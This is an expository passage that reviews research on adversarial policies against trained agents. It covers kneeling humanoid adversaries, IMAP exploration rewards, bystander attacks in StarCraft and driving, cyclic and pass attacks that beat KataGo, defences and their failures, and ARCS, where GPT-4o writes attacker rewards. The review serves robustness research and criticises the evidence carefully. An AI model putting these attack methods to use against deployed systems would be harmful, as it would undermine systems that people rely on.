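In Sumo Humans a player who falls loses, so the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88% of bouts while trying to tackle it. Against the other two victims, the adversary won 62% and 45% of bouts, fewer than the ordinary opponents won.

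The victims had only faced upright opponents, so they might have lost to the adversary's heap of limbs simply because it was unfamiliar. Gleave and colleagues tested this by having the victims play opponents that moved at random or not at all. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in You Shall Not Pass and the sumo games, so unfamiliarity alone can't explain the adversary's success there. In Kick and Defend they won 30% to 50% of the time. The kickers often missed even against these goalies, which makes the adversary's wins in that game less impressive.

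### Hiding the opponent from the victim

In the most informative experiment, Gleave and colleagues blinded the victim by replacing the part of its observation that describes the opponent's position with fixed values from a typical starting pose. They left the victim's policy unchanged. The table gives the opponent's share of wins in You Shall Not Pass.

| Opponent | Victim sees the opponent | Victim sees a fixed pose |
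|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, from self-play | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% or less |

Blinding the runner made it worse against an ordinary blocker but almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary must therefore win through what the runner sees, since physical interference would have worked on a blind runner too. The same trend appeared less clearly in the other games.

By moving its body, the adversary in effect perturbs the numbers that describe it in the victim's observation. Its joints limit how far it can change them, and its limbs can't pass through each other.

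The results also form a cycle in which the adversary beats the normal runner, the blind runner beats the adversary, and the ordinary blocker beats the blind runner. Self-play works best when policies can be ranked by strength, so that a policy that beats its current opponent also beats weaker ones. A cycle rules out such a ranking, which may explain why a billion steps of self-play did not remove this weakness. Gleave told Filan that training the self-play opponents further against the fixed victim did not improve them, even though they already won many games. Training an adversary from a random network produced strategies that self-play had never reached.

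Evidence on why the runner responds badly to its observations is weaker. Gleave and colleagues expected victims to be more vulnerable when the opponent controls more of their observation, so they compared the two sumo games. The opponent's pose takes up 24 numbers in the humanoid game and 15 in the ant game, and the adversary won much less often against ants. But ants also have four legs and a low center of mass, so they rarely fall whatever they observe. Filan suggested a match between an ant adversary and a humanoid victim, which would separate the two explanations.

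The researchers also recorded 128 internal values from the victim's network at each of 20,000 steps against an ordinary opponent, and fitted a statistical model (a mixture of 20 Gaussian distributions) to them. They then used this model to measure how probable the network's activity was against other opponents. The adversary produced the least probable activity, but the random opponent's was only slightly more probable, and that opponent hardly ever won outside Kick and Defend. In Sumo Humans, even other ordinary opponents produced activity as improbable as the random one did. Unusual activity therefore does not explain why victims lose to the adversary.

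Gleave guesses that the kicker learned to adjust its step to the direction the goalie was facing, so an extreme pose would trigger an extreme adjustment and throw the kicker off balance. Nobody had tested this at the time of the interview.

### Retraining stops one opponent and invites another

An obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary that beats it. Gleave and colleagues did this in You Shall Not Pass, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to about 10%. A runner that trained only against the adversary forgot how to play against an ordinary blocker. *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (Gleave, 2020) describes a better version, which retrained the runner for 20 million steps, with half the episodes against each kind of opponent. The ordinary blocker then won 57% of the time, up from just under half.

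The researchers then repeated the original attack on the retrained runners. The new adversaries won at least as often as the first one had, this time by lying on the ground where the runner would trip over them.

The defence blocked one strategy, but after another 20 million steps of training the opponent had learned a second that was just as good. Gleave takes the change of method as a sign that the retrained runners were meaningfully more robust, since confusing them no longer worked. The win rates don't support that for a user who only cares whether the runner reaches the finish line.

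The new adversaries also beat the original runner, which they had not trained against. They therefore transferred to another victim, but a very closely related one, because the retrained runners started from the original runner's weights.

### What the win signal left out

The adversaries learned from the result of each game, without instructions on how to move their limbs or what would confuse a runner. This makes the attack one of the least hand-designed in the literature. Gleave and colleagues tuned the training settings on Sumo Humans and Kick and Defend, and the same settings worked in a third game, You Shall Not Pass.

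The researchers' knowledge of the games still shaped the attacks through their choice of rules and roles. OpenAI's version of sumo counted a fall before any contact as a tie. Gleave and colleagues changed this so that the player left standing wins, which made it possible to win without touching the victim. In the other two games, they gave the adversary the defending role. A goalie or blocker wins if the victim fails, so making the victim malfunction is enough. An adversarial kicker would have to disable the goalie and then score. Gleave and colleagues tried training a kicker early on, but got weaker results and concentrated on the goalie. Gleave suspects that such a kicker exists but is harder to train.

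The attacker also had advantages that are rare outside a simulator. An episode of You Shall Not Pass lasts at most 500 steps, so 20 million steps allow at least 40,000 attempts, and episodes are short enough for the attacker to learn from a single reward at the end. The victim never learned from its losses. The simulator was free to run, and the victim's falls did no harm. The method might have failed in a longer game or against a victim that planned ahead. Gleave named AlphaGo as an untested example of a victim that plans ahead, and researchers have since attacked Go programs.

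### Four general reasons to explore

A win signal is useless until the adversary wins something. PPO explores by adding random noise to the adversary's actions, so an adversary that needs several unusual moves in a row may never stumble on them. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, replaced this aimless search with a method called IMAP, which pays the adversary for exploring as well as for winning. The adversary maximizes

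J = J_AP + τ J_I

where J_AP is the negative of the victim's success rate, J_I is an exploration term and τ sets its weight. Zheng and colleagues tried four exploration terms. In the table, d(s) is the share of time spent in state s under the adversary's current policy, and ρ(s) is the sum of these shares over all its policies so far.

| Term | What it rewards | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| State coverage | Spreading time evenly over many states | −Σ d ln d |
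| Policy coverage | Reaching states that earlier versions rarely reached | −Σ ρ ln ρ |
| Risk | Bringing the victim close to a chosen state s* | −Σ d ‖s − s*‖ |
| Divergence | Acting differently from earlier versions | Σ d · KL(π, π_m) |

KL is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and π_m is a network that imitates the adversary's earlier versions. IMAP estimates how often the adversary visits a state by measuring the distance to similar states in its records. A large distance means the state is rare.

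None of the formulas includes task-specific details such as balls, roads or finish lines. The risk term does need a target state, and someone who knows the task could choose a dangerous one. Zheng and colleagues used the victim's starting state as the default, which rewards the adversary for keeping the victim near where it started.

The same terms apply to an adversary that adds noise to observations and one that plays as an opponent. Zheng and colleagues tested noise-adding adversaries on nine tasks in which the victim receives its main reward only for reaching a goal. The victim scores close to 1 when it succeeds and around 0 when it fails, so a lower score means a stronger attack. Each reported score is an average over 1,000 episodes.

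| Task | No attack | SA-RL | State coverage | Policy coverage | Risk | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.16 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| Walker2d | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | −0.04 | 0.91 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.33 |
| Ant | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.43 | 0.12 |
| Humanoid, standing up | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
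| Humanoid, running | 0.96 | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| Ant in a U-shaped maze | 0.98 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.97 | 0.28 |
| Ant in four rooms | 0.91 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.74 | 0.24 |
| Robot arm reaching | 0.99 | 0.31 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

No exploration term was best on every task. Risk was the strongest on Hopper, Walker2d and the running humanoid, all of which fall easily, but had no effect on HalfCheetah. Divergence did best in the two navigation tasks. Policy coverage had the lowest average, and Zheng and colleagues recommend trying it first. On average, divergence was no better than SA-RL, which has no exploration term, and risk was worse.

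An attacker facing a new task would therefore have to try several terms and keep the best, which requires no insight into the task.

An exploration term can also distract the adversary from attacking. Zheng and colleagues added a rule that lowers the term's weight, τ, when the attack gets worse during training and raises it when the attack improves. In the four-room maze, the rule strengthened the risk attack, lowering the score from 0.74 to 0.22. On Walker2d, it made the same attack much weaker, raising the score from −0.04 to 0.80. The rule removes the need to search over schedules for τ, but researchers still have to test whether it helps in each environment.

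On the standard MuJoCo tasks, the best of IMAP's four terms beat SA-RL against 15 of 22 victims, many of which had been trained for robustness. This comparison gives IMAP four attempts and SA-RL one. The policy coverage term alone lowered the average return on all four bodies, by about 12% on Hopper and Walker2d but less than 2% on HalfCheetah and Ant.

Zheng and colleagues reran SA-RL with only a success signal in place of the victim's reversed reward, using the same ordinary victims and noise budgets as the original experiments. This cut Hopper's return to 80, compared with 636 under the reversed reward, but cut Ant's only to 351, compared with −872. The success signal gives the attacker nothing extra for making a robot run backwards, so the attacker has no reason to learn to do it.

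Zheng and colleagues trained opponents by combining policy coverage with the rule for τ. Compared with their own rerun of the 2019 method, this raised the adversary's win rate from 60% to 84% in You Shall Not Pass and from 47% to 57% in Kick and Defend. The original 2019 experiment had reported 86% in You Shall Not Pass, and there is no sign that the new method found a more serious weakness than the first adversaries had.

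The IMAP adversary found a different strategy. It stays on its feet for longer and moves to intercept the runner, as a competent blocker would. Hiding its position from the runner would test how much of its success still comes from confusing the runner. The exploration term could reward variety in the adversary's own states, the victim's states or both. When it rewarded variety only in the adversary's own states, the win rate fell back to 60%, so the benefit came from driving the victim into unfamiliar situations.

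All of these tasks run in MuJoCo and describe the state as a list of numbers, so the distance between two states is a reasonable guide to novelty. IMAP would probably need changes to work on Atari, because distance is a poorer guide when the states are raw screen images, a problem the enchanting attack also has.

### Bystanders as attackers

An attacker may not get to play against the victim. On a public road, for example, most cars are neither rivals nor partners of the car beside them. In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained such bystanders to make other agents fail. They used the driving simulator Highway-env and small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the victims fight an army run by the game's own program. In StarCraft, the attackers control extra units that belong to neither side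 and can't directly harm the victims' army.

A bystander has no score to maximize, so Peng and colleagues listed ways the victims' task could fail, such as damage to the victims or delay, and rewarded the adversaries with a weighted sum of progress toward each. For driving, the list included collisions, running out of time and breaking traffic rules. A person sets the weights for each task, so this reward requires more manual design than the win signal used in 2019. Later researchers have used language models to write such rewards.

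The second version of the reward needs much less. The adversaries see only part of the map, so they can't calculate damage or delay at every step. Peng and colleagues instead trained a network with memory, M, to guess how much each step contributed to the final result:

L = (R − Σ M(o_t))²

Here o_t is what the adversaries observe at step t. R is zero if the victims complete their task and a large positive number if they fail. The network spreads this single outcome over the steps that led to it, so the attacker only needs to know whether the victims succeeded. On one map, training took about 2 million episodes with this reward and 18 million with a reward of the older kind, both far too many to run against real cars.

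The table gives the victims' share of successful episodes.

| Task | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one marine against one | 1.00 | 0.04 |
| StarCraft, one colossus against 30 zerglings | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| StarCraft, eight marines against eight | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| StarCraft, mixed armies of ten | 0.96 | 0.00 |
| Highway, three victims and three attackers | 1.00 | 0.12 |
| Intersection, one victim and three attackers | 0.72 | 0.28 |

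The StarCraft victims had trained among neutral units that moved at random, so extra units were familiar to them. In the driving tasks, the attackers may have succeeded by getting in the way. Three hostile cars can block or hit one victim at an intersection however well it drives, so such a failure is weak evidence of a flaw in its policy. Gleave and colleagues' test of hiding the attackers from the victim would be unreliable here, because a driver that can't see other cars will hit them. A better control would be a careful human or hand-written driver facing the same attackers.

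Retraining had the same drawback as in the humanoid games. On one StarCraft map, it raised the victims' success under attack from 0 to 0.8 but cut their success without an attack from 0.95 to 0.35. PATROL, a defence for two-player games, kept success at 0.82 in the one-marine battle, but success fell to 0.38 when the attackers changed how many of them there were and trained again.

The same procedure worked in two unrelated simulators, which is better evidence that the method transfers than the MuJoCo results are. However, Peng and colleagues trained new adversaries for each task and left testing them on victims trained with a different algorithm to later work. They expect the adversaries to transfer to such victims because Huang and colleagues found that pixel noise transfers between networks for the same game. But that noise often lost much of its strength when transferred, and a bystander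 has to influence its victim through a long series of moves, each of which depends on the victim's reaction to the last.

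## Amateur-level play that defeats superhuman Go programs

The simulated wrestlers played worse than humans would and did not plan ahead, so they may have lost to strange opponents because they lacked skill. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much stronger victim, KataGo, which was the best publicly available Go program at the time and examines many continuations before each move. Their adversaries won more than 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, yet lost to a novice.

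### Capture, passing and the final count

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the intersections of a board, usually 19 × 19. Stones never move. Connected stones of one color form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures the group and removes it from the board. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. The player who controls more of the board wins.

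Stones that their owner can no longer save often remain on the board near the end of a game. Human players agree that these stones are dead and remove them before counting. Programs often use Tromp-Taylor scoring instead, which treats every stone on the board as alive. A player gets one point for each of their stones and one for each empty point that connects, through other empty points, only to their stones. One dead enemy stone can therefore cancel the points for a large territory.

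Wang and colleagues used a version of the rules that removes stranded stones only when the enemy group around them is "pass-alive", meaning that no sequence of moves could capture it even if its owner always passed.

### A search that asks the victim for its replies

KataGo's neural network outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of the chance of winning. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to build a tree of continuations. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional without search and better than any human when it uses more than 128 visits.

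As in the wrestling experiments, the adversary trained against a frozen victim. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. An ordinary Go program predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, which would be a mistake here because the two players are so different. The adversary's search therefore treats the two sides differently. When it is the adversary's turn in position x, the search follows the move leading to the position c with the highest value of

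V(c) + α π(c) √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average estimated value of the positions explored below c, π(c) is the probability that the adversary's network gives the move, S is the number of times the search has explored a position, and α sets the weight on exploration. Suppose α = 1 and S(x) = 101. A move with value 0.6, probability 0.5 and 49 earlier explorations scores 0.7. A move with value 0.4, probability 0.2 and 4 earlier explorations scores 0.8, so the search tries it next even though its estimated value is lower.

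When it is KataGo's turn, the adversary's search draws a move from KataGo's own network. This predicts KataGo exactly when it plays without search but underestimates its strength when it searches. A more accurate version reruns KataGo's full search at each of its turns, which multiplies the compute needed by the number of visits in each KataGo search.

The adversary started as a small random network, which would lose almost every game against a strong opponent. Wang and colleagues therefore trained it first against early published versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger version whenever its win rate passed a threshold. Once the adversary could beat the newest network playing without search, they gradually raised the victim's search to 131,072 visits. The adversary could learn something even from lost games, because KataGo's training method makes the network predict details such as who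 will own each point.

This training produced two attacks. The table gives their training compute and their win rates against the newest KataGo network of 2022. A dash means Wang and colleagues gave no exact figure.

| | Pass attack | Cyclic attack |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (days on one V100 graphics processor) | 20.4 | 2,223 |
| Share of KataGo's own training compute | 0.13% | 14% |
| Training games | 92,000 | 1.01 million |
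| Win rate, KataGo without search | 99.9% | 100% |
| Win rate, 8 visits | 15% | – |
| Win rate, 4,096 visits | – | 97% |
| Win rate, 1 million visits | – | 82% |
| Win rate, 10 million visits | – | 72% |

The two rates for the deepest searches come from only 50 games each. Training the cyclic attack took 14% as much compute as training KataGo but less than 2% as many games, because each game against a deeply searching victim takes a lot of compute. An earlier version trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo won 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

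### Winning because the victim passes

In the pass attack, the adversary secures one corner and leaves scattered stones in the areas that KataGo controls. A human would consider those stones dead and the game won for KataGo. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the scattered stones keep KataGo's territory from counting, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

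KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 sampled games. On average, it predicted after its last move that it would win by about 134 points, but it lost by 86 points one move later.

Wang and colleagues had switched off the features that make KataGo pass in a human way, and its network receives the scoring rules as an input, so it lost under rules it had trained on. This is their reply to the objection that the attack relies on a technicality that penalizes human-like passing. However, KataGo's developer, David Wu, estimated that these rules covered only between a few percent and 20% of its training data. The attack also stops working once KataGo searches with 32 or more visits, so it doesn't threaten KataGo at the settings people normally use.

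A hand-coded rule stopped the pass attack. It forbids KataGo from passing until its only legal moves are inside its own pass-alive territory. With this rule in place, the attack lost all 1,600 test games.

The rule also created a new weakness. Go has standoffs in which whoever moves first loses stones, so both players should leave them alone. The patched KataGo had to move when it should have passed. Another adversary learned to set up these standoffs and beat the patched program, but that adversary lost to the original KataGo.

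### The group that loops back on itself

Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against the patched KataGo, which produced the cyclic attack. In a typical game, the adversary plays poorly from the start, and KataGo soon estimates its chance of winning at over 90%. The adversary builds a small group that looks dead, and KataGo surrounds it with a chain of stones that connects back to itself. The adversary slowly surrounds that chain from outside. Even a human with a few months' experience might see the danger and save the stones, but KataGo often predicts a win with more than 99% confidence until one move before the capture.

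The capture removes so many stones that the adversary wins without relying on the scoring of stranded stones. The attack works with or without the passing rule, winning 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo and 97.3% against the original at 4,096 visits.

Wu suggests that the network passes information around the loop without detecting when it has returned to its starting point, so it counts the same liberties several times and rates the group as very safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for a problem specific to loops. When they changed one or two stones to break a loop, the evaluations of many KataGo networks changed dramatically, even though the state of the game was almost the same. The change also produced strong differences in a few channels of the network's 26th layer. A KataGo network later trained on circular groups differed from the original in the same channels. These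 channels show a symptom of the error, but its cause may lie in an earlier layer.

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to stop the attack. The adversary trained against deeper searches learned to set traps that KataGo had to look further ahead to avoid. The last move that could have saved KataGo came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture at the lower search level and 8.4 moves before it at 10 million visits. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and let it search them with 1 billion, but it still chose a losing move in all five. Even 10 million visits can take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

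The adversary performed best with 128 to 600 visits, and more search did not help. It wins by using a trap it has learned, and it plays the rest of the game badly. A public version played more than 2,300 games on the KGS Go server and ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues ran the cyclic adversary, without retraining, against two other programs at settings they expected to be superhuman. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). With so few games, the true rates could be anywhere from about 1% to 12%. A beginner-level player would normally win none, so the attack partly carried over but lost most of its strength. One reason is that the adversary's search still modeled its opponent as KataGo.

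Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert who co-wrote the paper, got much better results by studying the adversary's games and copying its strategy without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo run by someone else. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. Others later used cyclic attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt.

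The weakness is therefore much more common among Go programs than the adversary's results suggest. A trained adversary's responses are fitted to one victim, while a person who understands the trap can adapt when a different program makes a different move. Pelrine could also play well enough on the rest of the board for one large capture to decide the game, which the adversary might not have been able to do.

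He won by applying the idea behind the attack himself, which required an expert to understand it first. This differs from the two usual kinds of transfer, which are reusing the trained opponent and rerunning the training procedure on the other programs. It also puts closed programs at greater risk than one would infer from the 3.5% and 6.1% win rates, because an attacker could develop a strategy on an open program and then adapt it by hand.

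### Three defences and their next attackers

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions containing circular groups. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 400 games against a new network at 1,600 visits. After Wang and colleagues trained the adversary for another 1,155 processor-days, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000. The attack was still cyclic but appeared in a different part of the board. The extra training also lowered the adversary's win rate against the original KataGo from 97% to 56%.

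Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence at a later stage, along with two others:

- Position training is Wu's method. Tseng and colleagues attacked KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024, which had trained on circular groups for much longer.
- Iterated training alternates between attack and defence. In each of nine rounds, the victim played 18% of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved victim.
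- A new architecture replaced the convolutional layers of KataGo's network, which combine information from neighbouring points, with a vision transformer, which can compare distant parts of the board directly.

Each defence lost to at least one newly trained adversary. The table's last column compares the adversary's total training compute, including that of any earlier adversary it started from, with the victim's. A dash means there is no exact figure for that amount of search.

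| Victim | New attack | Win rate, 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 91% | – | – | 6% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | – | 65% | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic, large group | – | 75% | 56% | 9% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, from the final round | – | 59% | 42% | 26% |
| Iterated training | Cyclic, trained separately | 81% | 4% | – | 5% |
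| Vision transformer | Cyclic | – | – | 78% | 467% |

In the gift attack, which was new, the adversary lures KataGo into needlessly giving up two stones. KataGo could normally recapture one, but here that would repeat an earlier board position, which Go forbids, so the adversary can revive a group that had been dead. Pelrine reproduced the attack only against KataGo without meaningful search. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the attack requires more precision as the victim searches more.

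Wu added positions from the gift attack and the first cyclic attack in the table to KataGo's training. By May 2024, the gift adversary won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and that cyclic adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained the large-group attack. They started from an existing adversary, so the training took only 293 more processor-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the KataGo network that the attack beat.

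Iterated training gave the best evidence of partial protection. The separately trained adversary was trained without access to the victims from earlier rounds, which a real attacker might also lack, and it won only 4% of games at 4,096 visits. The adversary from the final round did far better, but its training had built on all the earlier rounds. Nine rounds of attack also used 18 times as much compute as nine rounds of defence, so a defender would have to use most of the available compute to find attacks.

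Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources. But the victims learn particular versions of the circular group instead of the general pattern, whereas a human who knows how to answer one version can answer nearly all of them. Iterated training, for example, produced attacks with small inner groups, large inner groups and inner groups with unresolved fights, and each change caused the victim trouble again.

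The vision transformer was a test of whether convolutional layers cause the weakness. It reached the level of top human players at 32,768 visits and won two of three games against professionals. Without retraining, the original cyclic adversary won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. Further training raised the adversary's win rate to 78% at 65,536 visits. The attacker used far more compute than the victim here, mostly because it started from the original adversary. The result shows that a program without convolutional layers can have the same weakness, but not that finding the weakness took little compute.

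Adversaries trained against one defended program also had uneven success against another. The adversary from the final round of iterated training won 36% of games against the December 2023 KataGo at 4,096 visits, while the cyclic adversary trained against that version of KataGo won only about 5% against the victim of iterated training.

### Self-play as a suspected cause

With convolutional layers ruled out, Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. A program that trains only against copies of itself may settle on a way of judging groups that works in its own games but fails on circular groups, which rarely appear there. But the transformer also kept KataGo's inputs and output layers, so the experiment does not isolate self-play.

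Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, provide evidence that complicates this explanation. They trained two networks on a million games between strong human players, without self-play. On 24 recorded games involving the cyclic adversary, the attack had a 70% probability of succeeding against the purely convolutional network and 24% against one that mixed convolutional and transformer layers. A network can therefore misjudge circular groups even without self-play training. Such groups are also very rare in human games, so a shortage of examples could explain the weakness whether a network learns from self-play or from human games.

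The mixed network's improvement is promising, but in the recorded games the network faced only a fixed attack. KataGo's position training also did well against a fixed attack, but not against a newly trained adversary.

The KataGo project released strong new networks in March and April 2026, almost two years after the newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked. The 56% win rate at 65,536 visits does not apply to these new networks. Their greater strength in ordinary games is not evidence that they are safe from attack, because the 2022 network was already far stronger than any human when it lost to a beginner-level opponent.

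### What the attackers had to know about Go

Wang and colleagues did not know about the circular-group weakness until their adversary found it. Training the adversary required only the rules, a win signal and a victim it could query, so they did not need a theory of where KataGo was weak.

Human knowledge of Go also shaped the attacks in other ways. Someone who understood safe territory devised the passing rule, which removed an easy way to win that might otherwise have kept the adversary from finding anything deeper. The adversary also inherited features that KataGo's developers had designed for Go, such as an input that marks stones the opponent can capture in a long forced sequence. When the gift adversary began dragging games out to the move limit during training, Tseng and colleagues had to make reaching the limit count as worse than an ordinary loss, and the adversary stopped doing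 it.

The method also takes a lot of computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) makes this criticism and presents MADRID, which doesn't train an adversary but searches directly for situations in which a trained policy plays badly. Wang and colleagues built one such situation by hand, a Go position in which black can always win with a simple strategy, yet KataGo lost 40% of the time as black against itself. Bringing about such a situation in a real game is harder than finding one.

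The procedure should work on other two-player games with a trainable victim, since little of it is specific to Go. However, every adversary in these two studies played Go, and nearly all the programs they beat had learned by a similar combination of self-play and tree search. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable and propose testing the attack on other games. They also suggest training methods that keep a population of different opponents, or the method behind a strong program for the board game Stratego. Neither study tested whether these methods would prevent the weakness.

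## Attacks whose settings are found by automated search

People still had to adjust the Go adversaries' training settings by hand. Every learned attack has such settings, and they must suit both the victim and the environment. Two systems automate this work. In ARCS, a language model writes the adversary's reward for each game. WMAttack searches over types of noise, budgets and other settings for each task.

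### How weak tuning makes a policy look safe

In *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026) trained MuJoCo policies with six defences and attacked each one with PA-AD under 432 combinations of settings. They found little overlap between defences in the most damaging 5% of combinations (about 22 per defence). Someone who tunes an attack against one policy and reuses the settings on another may therefore get a weak attack and conclude that the second policy is robust.

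Some of the mismatch could be due to chance, because training the same adversary twice can give different results. Repeating the search against one policy and comparing the two lists would show how much of it is.

The measured loss also depends on the type of attack. On Walker2d, policies trained against PA-AD earned a reward of 5,781 without an attack. The strongest of 600 SA-RL attackers reduced this to 4,701, and the strongest of 432 Robust Sarsa attackers reduced it to 1,624. Even with 600 attackers, a tester who used only SA-RL would have measured a loss of 19% instead of 72%.

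Averaging over attackers also hides failures. When Andam and colleagues ranked five policies by their mean or median return over the 432 attacker settings, a policy that collapsed under some of them came first. They prefer to rank policies by their lowest return, or by their average return against the most damaging few percent of attackers.

Thorough testing takes a lot of computation. One study ran 2,328 learned attackers against each policy, compared with 30 to 200 in most earlier work, and testing six methods took about 8,292 processor-hours per task. Random sampling takes less computation. If 5% of settings are very damaging, n random draws include at least one with probability 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 51% for 14 draws and 94% for 56. In the same study's trial with Robust Sarsa, random samples of up to 56 settings came closer to the strongest attack from the full grid as the sample grew, but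 never beat it.

A search can also miss damage because it covers the wrong kinds of attack. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* attributes the apparent success of recent image defences to the weakness of norm-limited noise, which barely changes what a picture shows even at fairly large budgets. Searching for better noise settings would not remove this limitation.

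### A language model as reward writer and judge

ARCS, the attack in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, trains an opponent against a frozen victim, as Gleave and colleagues did, but gives it a much more detailed reward than a win signal. OpenAI's GPT-4o both writes the rewards and judges them:

1. A person writes a prompt that describes the environment, its variables and the rules for winning.
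2. The model writes four candidate rewards as Python code.
3. Each candidate trains its own attacker for a limited time, while the program records the win rate and the size of each part of the reward.
4. A second prompt gives the model all four candidates with their records, and it picks the best.
5. The chosen code and its record go into the next request for candidates.

The researchers stopped after four rounds and 32 calls to the model, then trained the final attacker with the winning reward. The calls cost little, but the loop also trains 16 trial attackers. In the sumo prompt, each trial lasts 800 epochs. If an epoch is one training update of 2,048 steps, the trials total about 26 million steps, more than the 20 million in each 2019 adversary's entire training. A fair comparison would give the simpler methods the same extra training.

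### What the sumo prompt contains

The prompt for the humanoid sumo game describes all 395 numbers in a wrestler's observation, group by group. For example, the first 24 give the wrestler's position and joint angles, and the last four give the radius of the ring, each wrestler's distance from the edge and the time left. The prompt also gives the range of the 17 joint torques and defines a fall as a torso height below 1.

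It also contains advice on strategy. The attacker should learn to stand before approaching the opponent, knocking it over or pushing it out of the ring. The reward should have one part for standing and another for winning, with weights that depend on the attacker's current success rate.

The final reward follows this plan closely. It combines a standing score, based on the attacker's height, uprightness and speed, with a combat score, based on its distance to the opponent, its position in the ring and the opponent's balance. The combat score has a weight of 0.3 + 0.7w, where w is the attacker's win rate, and the standing score has the remaining weight. Standing therefore has 70% of the weight for an attacker that always loses and 28% for one that wins 60% of its bouts. At each step, the attacker receives γφ(new state) − φ(old state), where φ is the combined score, so it gains by increasing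 φ. The reward also includes bonuses for winning and penalties for wasted energy and time.

The researchers describe the sumo rewards as penalizing tilting and rewarding the attacker for destabilizing the opponent. The printed code penalizes tilting but barely rewards destabilizing the opponent. The term for the opponent's fall uses the opponent's latest state in both the old score and the new one, so it almost cancels out. Another term compares how upright the two wrestlers are, but its sign is reversed, so it slightly favors an attacker that leans more than its opponent. Overall, the code mostly rewards staying upright, moving closer and winning.

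That is sound strategy for any sumo wrestler, which makes it harder to accept the claim that the rewards exploit a particular victim's weaknesses. The prompt allowed the model to write rewards that call the victim's policy and measure how sharply its actions change when its observation changes. None of the three printed rewards (for sumo, You Shall Not Pass and Kick and Defend) does this. The blocker's reward in You Shall Not Pass encourages it to keep its height and stay in line with the runner, which is also competent play.

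The rewards could still be indirectly tailored to the victim, since the judge chose them after trial runs against it. Training attackers against a second victim with the first victim's reward would test this. If those attackers did just as well, the reward would be specific to the game rather than the victim.

### Success rates in six tasks

The researchers compared ARCS with two earlier methods for training an opponent. One uses only the win signal, and the other, from 2021, raises the attacker's reward while lowering the victim's. They ran the comparison on three of the MuJoCo games and three driving tasks in which the attacker's car tries to disrupt the victim as it merges, exits or passes an on-ramp. "Fine-tuning" in the table is a second stage of training that concentrates on critical states.

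| Task | Win signal | 2021 method | 2021 method, fine-tuned | Written reward | Written reward, fine-tuned (ARCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 59% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 79% | 80% | 85% |
| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 86% | 87% | 91% |
| Highway merge | 33% | 38% | 44% | 53% | 60% |
| Highway exit | 28% | 41% | 45% | 51% | 55% |
| Highway cut-in | 27% | 33% | 38% | 51% | 54% |

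ARCS did best in every task. The reward written by the language model, used alone, beat the 2021 method by 6 to 9 percentage points in the MuJoCo games and by 10 to 18 in the driving tasks. In the MuJoCo games, fine-tuning brought the 2021 method within one point of that reward, so most of the gain there could have been achieved without the language model.

The baselines also look weak. The win signal produced a 51% success rate in You Shall Not Pass, but Gleave and colleagues had reported 86% with the same kind of signal, slightly more than ARCS achieved. Their figure is for the best of five adversaries, and the training settings differed, so comparing the two results can't establish which method is better. Still, the higher figure is some evidence that more careful tuning of the baseline could remove much of ARCS's lead in that game.

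### Finding the states where a mistake costs most

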